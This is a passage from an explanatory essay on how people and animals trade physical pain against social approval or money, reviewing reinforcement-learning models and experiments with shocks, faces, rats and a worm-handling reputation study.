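# How an agent weighs physical pain against social approval

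## Primary rewards and the simple sum

In many choices, one option brings both physical pain and social approval. Suppose a woman stands on a jetty in January while her friends watch. Jumping into the near-freezing water will hurt, but her friends will probably cheer. If she stays dry, nothing much happens. Blood donors, recruits at an initiation and people who endure an ordeal to protect their reputation face similar choices. Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have studied how an agent (a person, an animal or a learning program) weighs the pain against the approval.

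In the simplest account, the simple sum, pain has a fixed negative value and approval has a fixed positive value. The agent adds up the values for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. This is a reasonable starting point but quite possibly wrong, and explaining where it might go wrong requires a few definitions.

### Rewards, values and exchange rates

A reward is a signed quantity that an agent learns from. The agent learns to seek outcomes with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones, so pain is a negative reward. In everyday speech, the word is tied to pleasure. Lin (2012), in *Neural and Behavioral Investigations of Social Reward Processing*, a doctoral thesis on how the brain handles smiles and money, gives both meanings: whatever reinforces behaviour, and whatever a person finds pleasurable. The two usually coincide, but the simple sum requires only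 the first.

Reward in this sense is a signal inside the agent that drives learning, as distinct from the event that triggers it, such as cold water or a cheer. Seymour's *Pain*, a review that treats pain as a teaching signal, similarly distinguishes pain from the nerve activity that detects a harmful stimulus. His example is a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling the hand away limits one burn, but most of the benefit comes from avoiding hot stoves afterwards.

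A primary reward is one whose value the agent did not have to learn from other rewards. Pain and food are the standard examples. Money is a secondary reward because people learn to value it for what it buys. Approval here means the good opinion of others, shown or expected, and includes praise, esteem and respect. Reputation is broader, since it is what a community believes about a person. A cheer from one friend when nobody else is around is approval, but it adds almost nothing to a reputation.

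Value is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward an option will bring. The woman on the jetty has a value for jumping before she jumps, and that estimate can be very inaccurate.

The last quantity is the exchange rate, the amount of one reward that just makes up for a unit of another. An observer has to infer it from the point of indifference, where the agent is equally willing to accept or refuse a package of the two. For example, hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer some species of shell to others, and experimenters can shock them inside the shell. According to *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods*, a review of experiments on fish and crustaceans, the crabs abandon a less preferred kind of shell at a lower voltage than a preferred kind. The difference in voltage measures how much more the crab values the preferred shell.

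### Four assumptions

Written out, the simple sum gives the jump this total:

total = (weight of pain × pain) + (weight of approval × probability of approval × approval)

Suppose both weights are 1. The cold is certain and counts for −6, while the cheer counts for +9 and has probability 0.8, because her friends are sometimes looking at their phones. The expected total for jumping is −6 + 0.8 × 9 = +1.2. Staying dry is worth 0, so she should jump. If p is the probability that her friends cheer, she breaks even when 9p = 6, or p = 2/3. If she thinks they are less likely than that to cheer, she should stay dry.

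Four separate assumptions hide in this little calculation.

Fixed size means that a given pain, or a given amount of approval, always counts the same. The cold is −6 today and −6 next week, whatever else she has been through in between. This is a convenient simplification. Seymour notes that people's reports of pain vary widely from moment to moment and that many emotional and cognitive influences affect pain. He thinks much of this variation is the system tuning its own teaching signal rather than noise.

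Independence means that neither reward changes the size of the other. The water hurts as much with an audience as without one, and the cheer is worth the same whether or not the jump hurt. This assumption also looks doubtful. Among the theories Seymour reviews is Howard Fields's motivation-decision model, in which the brain uses pathways involving the body's own opioids to reduce pain when a more important goal is at stake. If approval is such a goal, the audience makes the water hurt less. The cold also affects the approval, because her friends are cheering her for jumping into a freezing lake and wouldn't cheer if she got into a heated pool.

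Weighted sum is the claim that the agent combines rewards by multiplying each by a constant weight and adding the results. An agent could violate it even if every reward had a fixed size. For instance, she might refuse any pain worse than −8 no matter how large the approving crowd, whereas under a weighted sum a large enough crowd would always outweigh the pain.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether an agent stops adding pain and approval beyond some limit or whether the amounts being added change. Suppose three friends are just enough to keep her in the water for one minute and six are just enough for two, a constant rate of three friends a minute, but twelve are not enough for a third minute. The third minute may hurt more than the others did, the twelfth friend may add less than the third, or she may have a limit beyond which she stops adding. Her choices alone fit all three explanations,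 so an experimenter needs a separate measure of the pain or the approval to distinguish them.

The remaining assumption, future reward, is that an agent's choices aim at reward the agent itself will later receive. Some people appear to contradict this by accepting pain for the sake of what others will think of them after they die.

Each of the seven cases below tests one or more of these assumptions. The cases range from electric shocks traded for money to sacrifices that will never earn approval.

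### How a learner gets to the number

Nobody hands the woman a slip of paper with +1.2 on it. The usual account of how she could arrive at it is the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a model of conditioning from 1972 that Lin and Seymour both use. After each outcome the learner computes a prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected, and shifts its estimate by some fraction of that error:

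new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

Suppose the learning rate is one tenth and her estimate starts at 0. The friends cheer her first jump, so the total is −6 + 9 = +3. The error is also +3, and her estimate rises to 0.3. They cheer the second jump too, so the error is 2.7 and the estimate rises to 0.57. Nobody is looking the third time, so she gets −6. The error is −6.57, and the estimate drops to about −0.09.

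So after three jumps she thinks the plunge is slightly bad for her, when on average it is good. If she keeps jumping, her estimate will tend to rise towards 1.2, where the errors cancel out because four jumps in five bring a surprise of +1.8 and the fifth brings one of −7.2. Starting from 0, the average learner covers about nine tenths of that distance in 22 jumps. The estimate never quite settles, since every jump without approval lowers it again. But a learner who always chose the option with the higher estimate would have stopped after the third jump, and never found out that approval most of the time outweighs, on average, pain every time.

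The cold hurts at once, but the approval arrives later, perhaps much later, when the friends retell the story, so the learner has to work out which of its actions to credit. Seymour explains the solution offered by reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents which learn from reward. The learner treats the value of the next situation as a proxy for everything still to come, so it doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. Standing wet on the jetty with friends about to react is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Jumping brings −6 and leads to that situation, so jumping is worth −6 + 7.2 = 1.2. As this is repeated over a longer chain of events, the estimate moves back to the earliest reliable sign of what is coming.

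According to Seymour, current evidence suggests that the brain learns values for pain and values for relief from pain in parallel, and that the two interact when the animal chooses. One set of values approximates the worst case and the other the best case. Separate sets are compatible with the simple sum if the agent adds them at constant weights, but it may not. An agent that gave extra weight to the worst-case values would turn down plunges that it would accept under the simple sum.

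### From value to choice

Read strictly, the simple sum predicts that a woman who values the jump at +1.2 will jump every time. Real people are less regular than that, and if one refusal were enough to refute the theory it would be dead before lunch. The standard repair is the logistic choice rule, which turns a difference in value into a probability:

probability of jumping = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × D))

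Here D is the value of jumping minus the value of staying dry, and β measures how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. When D is 0, the probability of jumping is one half, whatever β is. With D = 1.2, she jumps about 77 per cent of the time if β = 1 and about 97 per cent if β = 3. If the chance of a cheer fell to one half, D would be −1.5, and with β = 1 she would still jump about 18 per cent of the time.

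Under this rule, doubling every reward has exactly the same effect on choice as doubling β. An experimenter who sees only choices therefore can't tell whether one person feels everything twice as strongly as another or just chooses more consistently. The exchange rate between pain and approval is unaffected, because β multiplies both and cancels out of their ratio. That is a good reason to describe preferences with exchange rates rather than by how much something "really" hurts.

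Lin's experiment shows what choice curves look like when one of the rewards is social. Twenty-seven women played a game with cartoon slot machines in a brain scanner, and Lin analysed data from 22 of them. In one version, the machines paid a dollar, took a dollar or did nothing. In the other, a winning outcome was a photograph of a smiling stranger with a spoken word such as "bravo" or "fantastic", and a losing one was an angry face with a word such as "stupid" or "moron". Each version had 148 trials, and in 100 of them the players had a real choice between a neutral machine and a good or bad one. They had to learn by trial and error which machine was which.

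The choice curves were S-shaped in both versions, with an even split where the two machines had equal value, and the curve for faces did not differ significantly from the curve for money. This fits the logistic rule fairly well, but a logistic curve would be symmetrical, and players picked the good machine almost every time once its advantage was large enough, while they picked the neutral machine over a clearly bad one only about 80 per cent of the time. The fit is also somewhat weaker evidence for the rule because Lin estimated a machine's value from how often the player had chosen it in its last ten appearances, so the curve partly relates choices to other choices.

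Players also learned more slowly from faces than from money. By the tenth exposure they chose the good money machine 92 per cent of the time and the good face machine 72 per cent, although the gap had closed by the last third of the trials. Lin suggests that a dollar may have been worth more to them than a stranger's smile. Players were also slow to avoid the bad machines, and one of her explanations is that people who stop choosing an option stop learning about it.

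### Is approval a primary reward?

Almost everyone agrees that pain is primary. There are three views about approval, and the +9 in the example is compatible with all three.

One view is that approval is an unlearned drive, so people are born to enjoy being liked much as they are born to enjoy sugar. Byrnes's *Social drives 1*, for instance, traces this drive to an inborn circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A rival view is that approval is a learned stand-in for care and protection. The people who smile at a baby also feed it, warm it and pick it up, so the baby learns to find smiles rewarding in themselves. A third view is that approval is only a means to the benefits of cooperation. On this view, the woman wants her friends to think well of her because people with a good reputation get help, jobs and allies.

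The choice between these views affects the sum. If approval is only a means, an analyst who credits the jump with +9 for the cheer and again with the favours that follow has counted one benefit twice, whereas both entries belong in the sum if approval is a drive. The views also differ on what should happen when the benefits stop. A learned stand-in should slowly lose its power once smiles stop predicting care, and a pure means should lose it as soon as the agent understands that no benefits will follow. If approval is an unlearned drive, applause from strangers on a foreign beach should still feel good. But a habit learned over twenty years may take a long time to fade, so enjoying that applause once is only weak evidence that approval is an unlearned drive.

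Brain imaging might break the tie. *Social and monetary reward learning engage overlapping neural substrates* (Lin, Adolphs and Rangel, 2011) reports the slot-machine experiment and describes substantial overlap between the brain's responses to faces and money at every stage of learning. In both versions, activity in the same part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead near the midline, rose and fell with the value of the machines on offer, and later with the size of the reward. The experiment also included trials with no choice, and so no correct answer. The signal for faces was about as strong as the signal for money in those trials too, which suggests that a smile does more than tell players they chose correctly.

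The evidence for shared prediction-error activity is weaker than the published abstract suggests. In the thesis version, the shared activity in the striatum, a deep brain structure that many studies tie to prediction error, appeared only when Lin relaxed her statistical threshold. At the threshold she used for everything else, prediction errors about faces correlated with activity in no brain region. Other work does support an overlap. *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum* (Izuma, Saito and Sadato, 2008) scanned 19 people to see whether gaining a good reputation activates the same circuitry as money, and Lin counts it as strong early evidence of at least partial overlap.

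Even a complete overlap between the brain's responses to approval and to money would not show that approval is a primary reward, because money is the standard example of a learned one. If a region responds to money, its response to approval cannot show whether approval had to be learned. One of the stimuli was the word "bravo", whose meaning people have to learn. Lin describes the faces as a reward that people should experience without any prior learning, but her design assumes this and the scans do not test it. Her players were between 18 and 28 and had been learning about smiles all their lives.

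The overlap modestly supports the idea of a common scale, which any agent that adds pain to approval would need. Lin cautions that a scanner cannot resolve single neurons, so separate populations of neurons for faces and for money could lie side by side within the same region. Her players were also all women.

Two behavioural findings also bear on the question. Lin notes that newborns turn towards face-like patterns within minutes of birth, so some interest in faces comes before learning, but this doesn't show that newborns want approval. In *Impaired Learning of Social Compared to Monetary Rewards in Autism*, Lin and her colleagues gave the same task to autistic adults, who learned about as well as others from money but less well from faces. If the brain handled both rewards identically, an impairment in one should also affect the other, so something about social reward is separate. The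 autistic players may have a weaker inborn drive for social reward, or they may have paid less attention to faces in childhood and so learned less from them. The finding is therefore consistent with social reward being either inborn or learned.

### Company at the price of a shock

Animals provide a clearer example of this trade-off, because both sides are plausibly unlearned. Rebecca Dunlop, Sarah Millsopp and Peter Laming of Queen's University Belfast gave goldfish and trout electric shocks in one part of their tank. Practical Fishkeeping's *Goldfish remember pain* reported that the goldfish avoided the place for at least 24 hours, and that trout responded similarly but strayed into the shock areas more often. The presence of another fish changed the response, and *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes the behaviour as a trade-off between avoiding the shocks and being near a companion.

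Researchers disagree about whether fish feel pain. Sneddon (2011) argues in *Pain Perception in Fish* that they probably do, against critics who see only reflexes in an animal without a neocortex. The simple sum can stay mostly neutral, because a shock that teaches a fish to keep away is a negative reward whether or not it hurts. But the sum describes choices, so it would not apply if the fish were only reacting by reflex. The best reply to the critics is that fish may trade off avoiding a shock against staying near a companion. A pure withdrawal reflex would send the fish away from the shock whatever the surroundings, so if a companion changes what the fish does, the fish is weighing the two somewhere in its brain.

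The best-known rat experiments offer a choice between company and drugs, then add pain. The review *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* says that the rats were first housed in pairs, with one of each pair becoming the chooser and the other its partner. One lever delivered a drug and another opened a door to the partner. *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), a summary from NIDA, the US drug-abuse institute where the team worked, says the rats opened the door more than 90 per cent of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. The paper itself, *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (Venniro et al., 2018), found that the preference held across drugs, doses and both sexes, but weakened when company was delayed or came with punishment. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, a paper on reward-based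 addiction treatment, reports that in a later experiment with cocaine, every rat chose company every time unless the experimenters delayed it considerably or punished the choice.

The simple sum predicts this result, because adding a negative number for the shock to the company side lowers the total. Almost any theory in which pain matters predicts the same thing, so this is a weak test. A stronger test would vary the shock and the amount of company together and check whether the exchange rate between them stays constant.

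The value of company relative to drugs also varies between studies. *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model* reports the opposite preference to the earlier work, in a common laboratory strain. In training sessions on alternate days, the rats pressed about 34 times a session for alcohol and about 8 times for a cagemate. More time with the cagemate did not change the result. The drug and the set-up both differed from the earlier work, so this does not refute the idea that company has a fixed reward size, but it does suggest that a value for company measured in one laboratory should not be applied in another.

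Company also differs from approval, which requires an onlooker with an opinion of the agent. A fish beside another fish, or a rat behind an open door, gets a companion, but neither experiment depends on what the companion thinks of it. On the jetty, the friends provide both company and approval. To separate the two, one would have to ask the friends to stay where they are but turn their backs.

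## Electric shocks taken for money

The most precise measurements of how people combine pain with a benefit come from experiments that pay people to take electric shocks, because money is much easier to control than approval. An experimenter can raise an offer by three pence, repeat the choice hundreds of times and find out how much money just makes up for a shock. With approval, an experimenter can get three friends to cheer instead of two, but nobody knows whether the third cheer increases the approval by half, and the friends will probably lose enthusiasm after a few dozen trials.

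Money is worth the same however a person earns it, whereas friends cheer a jump into a lake partly because the water is cold. These experiments can therefore show whether pain changes the value of an unrelated benefit, but they leave out the approval that pain itself creates. Experimenters can't simply add approval to the payment, since paying for an admirable act may remove the approval for it. If adding the separate values of pain and benefit fails to predict choices even with money, it is unlikely to do better with approval, though it might work with money and still fail for the jump into the lake.

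### Two faces and a shock

Talmi, Dayan and colleagues (2009), in *How Humans Integrate the Prospects of Pain and Reward during Choice*, scanned 21 people as they played a game for money and shocks, and analysed the results of 18. They excluded two people whose choices were extreme outliers and one who hardly ever chose the option likely to bring a shock. The last exclusion is a slight pity, because someone who refuses nearly every shock may have a limit beyond which money no longer affects their choice.

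The experimenters set the shock's strength for each participant by raising the current through an electrode on the back of the left hand until the participant called it the strongest pain they could tolerate without distress. A second electrode delivered a touch that the participant could barely feel.

The options were photographs of men with neutral expressions. One pair of faces always went with the painful shock and another pair with the touch. Within each pair, one face brought an outcome 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Participants learned these odds over 88 practice trials with no money at stake.

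The real game had 384 trials, half with each pair. Each trial showed the two faces and an amount of money, which was either zero or a gain or loss of between 10p and 57p. The participant had two seconds to pick a face. If the chosen face led to a shock (or touch), the participant also received the gain or loss. Otherwise they got neither.

Suppose the pain faces appear with a gain of 40p. On average, the 75 per cent face brings 30p and three quarters of a shock, while the 25 per cent face brings 10p and a quarter of a shock. Choosing the 75 per cent face therefore means accepting an extra half a shock for an extra 20p, which is the same rate as a whole shock for 40p. Under the simple sum, the participant should favour the 75 per cent face whenever the gain on offer exceeds the price they put on a shock.

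The touch trials are the comparison. People have no reason to avoid a touch, so they should take the 75 per cent face for any gain and the 25 per cent face for any loss, and their choices did switch sharply around zero. On pain trials, they should switch at a higher offer. If pain only subtracts a fixed amount from the value of an offer, the whole choice curve should move sideways and keep its slope.

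### A sideways shift or a flatter slope

Talmi and colleagues fitted three models to the choices, all built on the logistic choice rule. A money-only model ignored the shocks. An additive model, which is the simple sum, gave the shock a fixed cost for each person. An interactive model also allowed pain to change how much each penny counted. The interactive model can be written like this:

D = a × money − b × pain − c × pain × money

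D is the advantage of the 75 per cent face over the 25 per cent face, and pain is 1 on pain trials and 0 on touch trials. If c is zero, this is the additive model. If c is positive, a penny has weight a on touch trials but only a − c on pain trials, which violates the independence assumption.

A model with more parameters can always fit the same choices at least as well, so Talmi and colleagues compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each parameter. Lower scores are better. The money-only model scored 4128, the additive model 3851 and the interactive model 3841.

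Subtracting a fixed amount of value for the shock accounted for most of the improvement, 277 points. Letting pain also change the value of the money gained added only 10 more. This interaction initially improved the fit by 118 points, but it needed an extra parameter for each of the 18 people, and adjusting for those parameters removed about 108 points.

The usual conversion of a 10-point difference in BIC to odds of about 150 to 1 assumes that a single model holds for everyone, and a few people with very flat curves could account for all ten points. Pain flattened the response to money in 11 of the 18 participants. In the other seven it only moved the curve sideways, as the simple sum predicts. The idea that only some people add pain and money together fits the data at least as well as the idea that the two interact a little in everyone.

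An invented example shows how much the interaction could matter. Suppose each penny adds 0.10 to D on touch trials and a shock subtracts 1.5. Under the additive model, an offer of 20p with a shock gives D = 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the chance of choosing the shock option is 62 per cent. If pain also reduces each penny's contribution to D to 0.06, then D = 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3 and the chance is 43 per cent.

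| Offer | Touch only | Shock, additive model | Shock, interactive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20p | 88% | 62% | 43% |
| 40p | 98% | 92% | 71% |

The additive person breaks even at 15p a shock and the interactive person at 25p. If the pain doubles, the additive person's break-even payment also doubles, to 30p. The interactive person now needs 150p, because each penny is worth only 0.02 to them and must offset pain that counts for 3. At two and a half times the original pain, a penny is worth nothing to the interactive person, so no amount of money is enough.

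So this person would appear to have an absolute limit on pain, even though the formula doesn't explicitly include one. At still higher pain, the formula implies that extra money would make the offer worse. That makes no sense, so the formula can only be an approximation for modest pains.

In the experiment, pain reduced choices of the shock option at the lower offers but had no detectable effect in the upper half of the range of gains. A plain sum can produce this pattern without any interaction. In the additive column of the table, the shock lowers the chance of choosing the shock option by 26 percentage points at 20p but by only 6 at 40p, because someone who takes nearly every offer at 40p is far from the point of indifference. In the interactive column, it still lowers the chance by 27 points at 40p. An effect that disappears at high offers is therefore, if anything, closer to the additive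 pattern.

The offers were probably too generous. On trials that combined pain with a gain, participants rated their conflict at about 4 on a nine-point scale, and Talmi and colleagues suspect that lower offers would have revealed a stronger effect of pain. For ethical reasons, they could not use stronger shocks, so the study provides little evidence about the pains that would best test whether people simply add pain and money together.

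The instructions may also have affected participants' choices. The experimenters told participants that their goal was to maximise earnings and minimise pain, which comes close to telling them to trade one off against the other. They also said that participants were free to play however they liked, but hearing that earnings were part of the goal may well have led participants to give money more weight than they otherwise would have.

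### Other explanations for the flatter slope

The slope might be flatter because people choose less consistently when they expect a shock, rather than because pain makes money worth less to them.

A person might value a penny at 0.10 and put a fixed price of 25p on a shock, but respond 40 per cent less strongly to differences in value on pain trials. For this person, D = 0.6 × (0.10 × money − 2.5) = 0.06 × money − 1.5, which is exactly the interactive curve from the example. When each person faces only one strength of shock, choices alone cannot show whether pain reduces the value of money or the person follows the simple sum but responds less strongly on pain trials.

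Talmi and colleagues tested a related model in which how strongly people want to avoid the shock varies randomly from trial to trial. It scored 3878, worse than even the additive model. They also think it unlikely that people would still be so unsure about a shock they had felt about 40 times in practice. This is a reasonable argument against that kind of random variation, but it doesn't rule out that people's choices were noisier in general.

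Some independent evidence suggests that pain changes how people choose. In *The exploration-exploitation dilemma in pain* (Krypotos, Crombez and colleagues, 2022), about 50 people in each of three experiments moved a joystick towards one of four squares. Each square had its own probability of a shock, and in two of the experiments the squares could also give lottery tickets. People gave the tickets more weight than the shocks, but straight after a shock they were more inclined to try a different square than to stay with one that had been giving tickets. The comparison with the game with the faces is loose, because here people were responding to pain they had already felt, while in that game the pain was still to come.

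Talmi and colleagues' brain scans are better evidence that pain reduces the value of money, because inconsistent choosing would not obviously weaken a brain signal for money. Activity in the ventral striatum and part of the anterior cingulate cortex rose with the amount of money people expected, but it rose less on pain trials than on touch trials. People whose slopes were flatter under pain also sweated more in response to the shock, with a correlation of −0.49 between slope and sweating.

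However, Talmi and colleagues could not test for additive effects of pain in the scans, so they never used the scans to compare the additive and interactive models directly. They call their follow-up analyses exploratory and ask for replication.

Another possible explanation is that money has diminishing returns. Talmi and colleagues assumed that every penny counts equally, which seems fair for sums below 60p. *Neurobiology of Value Integration* (Park, Kahnt and colleagues, 2011) tested this assumption and found that the case for interaction partly depends on it.

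The researchers scanned 24 men, each of whom accepted or rejected 240 offers. Each offer paired a shock at one of five strengths with a payment of 1 to 99 euro cents. The researchers set the strengths for each man so that each step up felt like an equal increase in unpleasantness. At the end, they drew 15 trials at random from each of the four runs and delivered both the money and the shock for any offer he had accepted, which gave the men a reason to take every offer seriously.

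Park and colleagues then compared additive and interactive models, each with straight-line and curved values. They fitted each model to three of the runs and tested its predictions on the fourth. The interactive model predicted choices better with straight-line values, but with curved values the difference was small and not significant (p = 0.21).

Pain and money can appear to interact simply because each extra cent adds less value than the last. Suppose the value of money is the square root of the number of cents. Raising an offer from 4 cents to 16 then adds 2 units of value, but raising it from 64 to 76 adds only about 0.7. A man is undecided at small offers when the shock is weak, and at large offers, where each cent adds less value, when it is strong. His choices therefore respond less to money under strong pain, even though the pain hasn't changed how much he values the money.

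This explanation is consistent with the simple sum, because forty cents still has a fixed value, though it is less than twice that of twenty.

Park and colleagues used the brain scans to choose between the curved models, which had explained behaviour equally well. In the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, the lowest part of that region, activity followed the values from the interactive models more closely than those from the additive ones, whether the values were straight or curved. They regard this as decisive, but it is probably only suggestive, because they used a fairly lenient statistical threshold and only the scans distinguished the curved models. Still, two laboratories using different tasks have now found signs of interaction in roughly the same part of the brain.

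### Rivals to the simple sum

Talmi and Pine (2012), in *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes*, describe four ways pain and money could interact, as alternatives to the additive model, and suggest two tests to tell them apart. The first test is whether extra money counts for less or more when pain comes with it. The second is what a model predicts when there is pain but no money. In the table, M is the value of the money, P is the disutility of the pain, and k and c are constants.

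| Model | Value of the offer | Extra money when there is more pain | Pain with no money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | M − P | Counts the same | Negative |
| Ratio | M / P | Counts for less | Zero |
| Hyperbolic | M / (1 + k × P) | Counts for less | Zero |
| Shifted reference point | Value of (money − compensation expected for the pain) | Counts for more | Negative |
| Bilinear | M − P − c × M × P | Counts for less or more, depending on c | Negative |

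The bilinear model is the interactive model from the experiment with the faces. The hyperbolic model has the same shape as the curve found in research on delay, where a reward loses value quickly over the first days of waiting and more slowly afterwards. In the model with a shifted reference point, a person who agrees to something unpleasant comes to expect fair compensation, so the first few pounds only cancel a loss and later pounds feel like a gain.

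The ratio and hyperbolic models do quite poorly on the second test. Both give every shock a value of zero when no money is on offer, so they predict that people won't care whether an unpaid shock is mild or severe. These models could still describe choices in which every option pays something. But Talmi and Pine point out that both shock experiments included offers that people probably saw as bad overall, such as a cent for a strong shock, and a workable model has to allow negative values for such offers.

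The additive model has also succeeded outside the pain laboratory. Talmi and Pine describe a study of starlings that could either walk to a small amount of food or use more energy flying to a larger amount. Subtracting the energy used from the energy gained predicted the birds' choices better than dividing one by the other. This choice suits an additive model, though, because the energy used and the energy gained are measured in the same units.

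To run the second test with approval, an experimenter would need trials in which people choose between two shocks with nobody watching.

### Expected pain and felt pain

*The neural signature of the decision value of future pain* (Coll, Slimani and colleagues, 2022) is a more recent study that bears on whether the brain puts pain and money on a common scale. The researchers scanned 57 people as they accepted or rejected offers of money for pain. According to QPRN (2022), a pain research network in Quebec, there were ten levels of shock and ten levels of payment, and participants had to accept the pain to get the money.

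Coll and colleagues analysed activity across the whole brain rather than one region at a time, and found a pattern that predicted both how much pain an offer involved and whether the person would accept it. Activity in regions that respond to rewards lowered the predicted pain, while activity in regions involved in attention, negative emotion and control raised it.

In a statement from McGill University, the senior researcher, Mathieu Roy, says that activity in the ventral striatum rose with the money on offer and fell in proportion to the pain. He calls this "almost a common currency". It is better evidence for a common scale than the overlap between smiles and dollars, because money and pain move the signal in opposite directions, while smiles and dollars are both rewards. It doesn't show that the brain simply adds the two values, because the interactive model also has money raising the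 total and pain lowering it. That model differs only in how much a penny adds when the shock is strong.

The pattern for future pain overlapped with the brain's response to unpleasant pictures but was distinct from its response to pain that people were actually feeling. So a person deciding whether to take a shock seems to use something closer to a general estimate of how bad the outcome will be than a faint replay of the pain. That estimate can be wrong. A woman who has never been in cold water may weigh the jump carefully and still find the cold worse than she expected.

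The difference between expected and felt pain may also explain why two studies appear to conflict on how pain affects people's response to money. *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* (2017) reports an experiment in which 107 people made choices about money, with and without painful heat on the forearm. In pain, they took more risks when they stood to gain, but not when they stood to lose, and they more often chose a smaller sum now over a larger one later. The paper interprets this as pain making money more appealing because it could offset the discomfort. Talmi and colleagues, by contrast, found that the prospect of a shock made people respond less to money.

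The two findings are compatible because the heat came whatever people chose. Someone already in pain may want money as consolation, while someone who can still avoid the pain has a reason to turn the money down. Riskier choices are also only indirect evidence that pain makes money more appealing, since pain could make people gamble simply by distracting them. Either way, independence looks doubtful when pain is already present, and the direction of the effect may depend on whether the person can still refuse.

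### The price of a shock

All of these models treat a given shock as equally bad for a given person every time. An experiment published in the same year as the game with the faces suggests that it may not be.

In *The Price of Pain and the Value of Suffering*, Vlaev, Seymour and colleagues (2009) set up a small health market in which people bid money in an auction for relief from electric shocks. An auction is a good way to find out how much relief is worth to people if a buyer's own bid doesn't set the price they pay, because then nobody gains by bidding less than that amount.

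The bids depended heavily on circumstances. People paid more for relief when they had more cash on hand, but their overall wealth made no difference. They also paid more to avoid a medium shock when the other shocks were weak than when they were strong.

Under fixed size, neither change should happen. If a person would pay 20p to escape a medium shock, they should still pay 20p after the experimenter gives them more coins, provided they could already afford it, and after a run of weak shocks. If the price rises to 35p, then the pain has become worse, each penny has become less valuable to them, or they never had a settled price.

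People seem to treat the cash supplied for the experiment as a separate budget and spend some share of it on relief. Their bids don't fit the economists' explanation of diminishing returns, in which a penny becomes less valuable because richer people miss it less. A few extra coins barely make anyone with a bank account richer, so overall wealth should have mattered more than the cash supplied, but it didn't.

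The effect of neighbouring shocks is harder to dismiss as an effect of money. People may judge a pain by its rank among recent pains, so the medium shock is the worst in one series and a relief in another. If so, how bad it seems depends on the shocks around it, and an exchange rate between pain and money measured in one series will be wrong in the next.

Slimani, Rainville and Roy (2021), in *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making*, found the same kind of instability when people took shocks for money instead of paying to avoid them. Their earlier conference abstract, *The price of pain* (2018), describes three groups of 30 volunteers who received shocks to the ankle. The shocks ranged from the point where each person first felt pain to the most they could tolerate. The offers were spread evenly between $0 and $5 for one group, evenly between $0 and $10 for another, and on an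 exponential scale from $0 to $5 for the third.

People who saw offers of up to $10 demanded more money for the same pain than people who saw offers of up to $5. The exponential scale, which changed the mix of offers within the same range, made people more willing to choose profit. The shocks had not changed, so it seems unlikely that the pain had a fixed price in dollars.

Reviewers for the journal *eLife* found the data in *The aversive value of pain in human decision‐making* compelling but thought other explanations remained possible. One possibility is that people had good reason to be choosy. If each shock makes the next one harder to bear, accepting a poor offer now makes a good offer later less attractive. Someone who expects offers of $10 should therefore turn down some offers that they would accept if the most they could expect were $5. Such a person could still put a fixed money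 value on pain at each level of soreness. This explanation would apply less easily to the auction, where people paid more to avoid a medium shock after weaker shocks than after stronger ones.

Slimani and colleagues also found that the price of pain rose with roughly the square of its expected intensity, so doubling the intensity would roughly quadruple the price. This finding is easier to reconcile with the simple sum, since each intensity can still have its own fixed negative value, but an experimenter can't assume that this value is proportional to the intensity. Participants also took longer to accept very painful offers, regardless of how much money came with them. Slimani and colleagues suggest that this may reflect an automatic tendency to avoid pain, which works alongside the weighing of costs and benefits.

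Having to wait for a shock can also change how bad it is. *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2013) starts from evidence that many people prefer to get pain over with, as if waiting for it were itself unpleasant. If a shock counted only for how much it hurt, people should prefer to put it off, since they generally give less weight to distant outcomes. A defender of the simple sum can add dread to the total as a separate negative reward. But the total for the jump then depends on how long the woman has to stand on the jetty before jumping, so a single figure of −6 for the cold isn't enough.

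The best defence of the view that people's dislike of a shock has a fixed size is that they have stable valuations but are bad at turning them into prices. Hardly anyone has ever paid to avoid a shock to the hand, so when asked for a figure, people rely on the only clues available, which are the cash in front of them and the range of offers. The price they give could therefore change even if their dislike of the shock stays the same.

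This is plausible, but random noise could not explain the results. Noise would scatter bids in both directions and leave the average unchanged, whereas the prices in these experiments moved in predictable directions. The defence works only if context biases how people translate pain into money. An experiment without money could test this. If only the translation is unstable, people who have felt a run of weak shocks should make the same choices between, say, one strong shock and three medium ones as people who have felt a run of strong shocks. If those choices also change with the context, the value of the pain itself is unstable.

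The answer matters more for approval than for money, because people weighing pain against approval don't have to name a price. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to swim in cold water for her friends' good opinion. A bias that arises only when people convert pain into money would not affect her choice. But if a pain counts for less after worse pains, she should need fewer friends cheering her on after a morning in even colder water.

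## Pain and disgust endured to keep a good name

In the shock experiments, people accepted pain for money, and their reputations were not at stake. To test what people will endure to keep a good name, an experimenter has to threaten it. In *Death Before Dishonor*, Vonasch, Reynolds and colleagues (2018) did this by making students at Florida State University choose between a short ordeal and an e-mail telling the whole university that they were racist.

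### A container of worms

The researchers could not ethically ruin anybody's reputation, so they staged a threat to do so. They told 123 undergraduates that the university was investigating racism among its students and would e-mail their scores on a test of it to others. Each student saw a printed copy of the e-mail, which listed some harms of implicit racism, such as unfair hiring, and had a space for the student's name, subject and score. The highest scorers would appear at the top.

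The students then took a real implicit association test, which estimates attitudes from how quickly people respond to items on a screen, but their answers did not affect their scores. Some received a score of 31, which the e-mail's chart labelled "not very racist", and the others received 97, labelled "extremely racist".

A research assistant then told the students that another study would soon use superworms, which are repulsive but harmless, and that its procedure needed a trial run. Students could keep their scores private if they held a hand in the container for a full minute while the worms crawled over it. They looked at the worms and read the e-mail aloud before deciding whether to do it.

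Of the 46 students with the high score, 14 (30.4 per cent) chose the worms, compared with 2 of the 51 with the low score (3.9 per cent). These figures exclude three students with high scores who refused both options and ended the experiment. They also exclude 20 Black students, although including them did not change the pattern.

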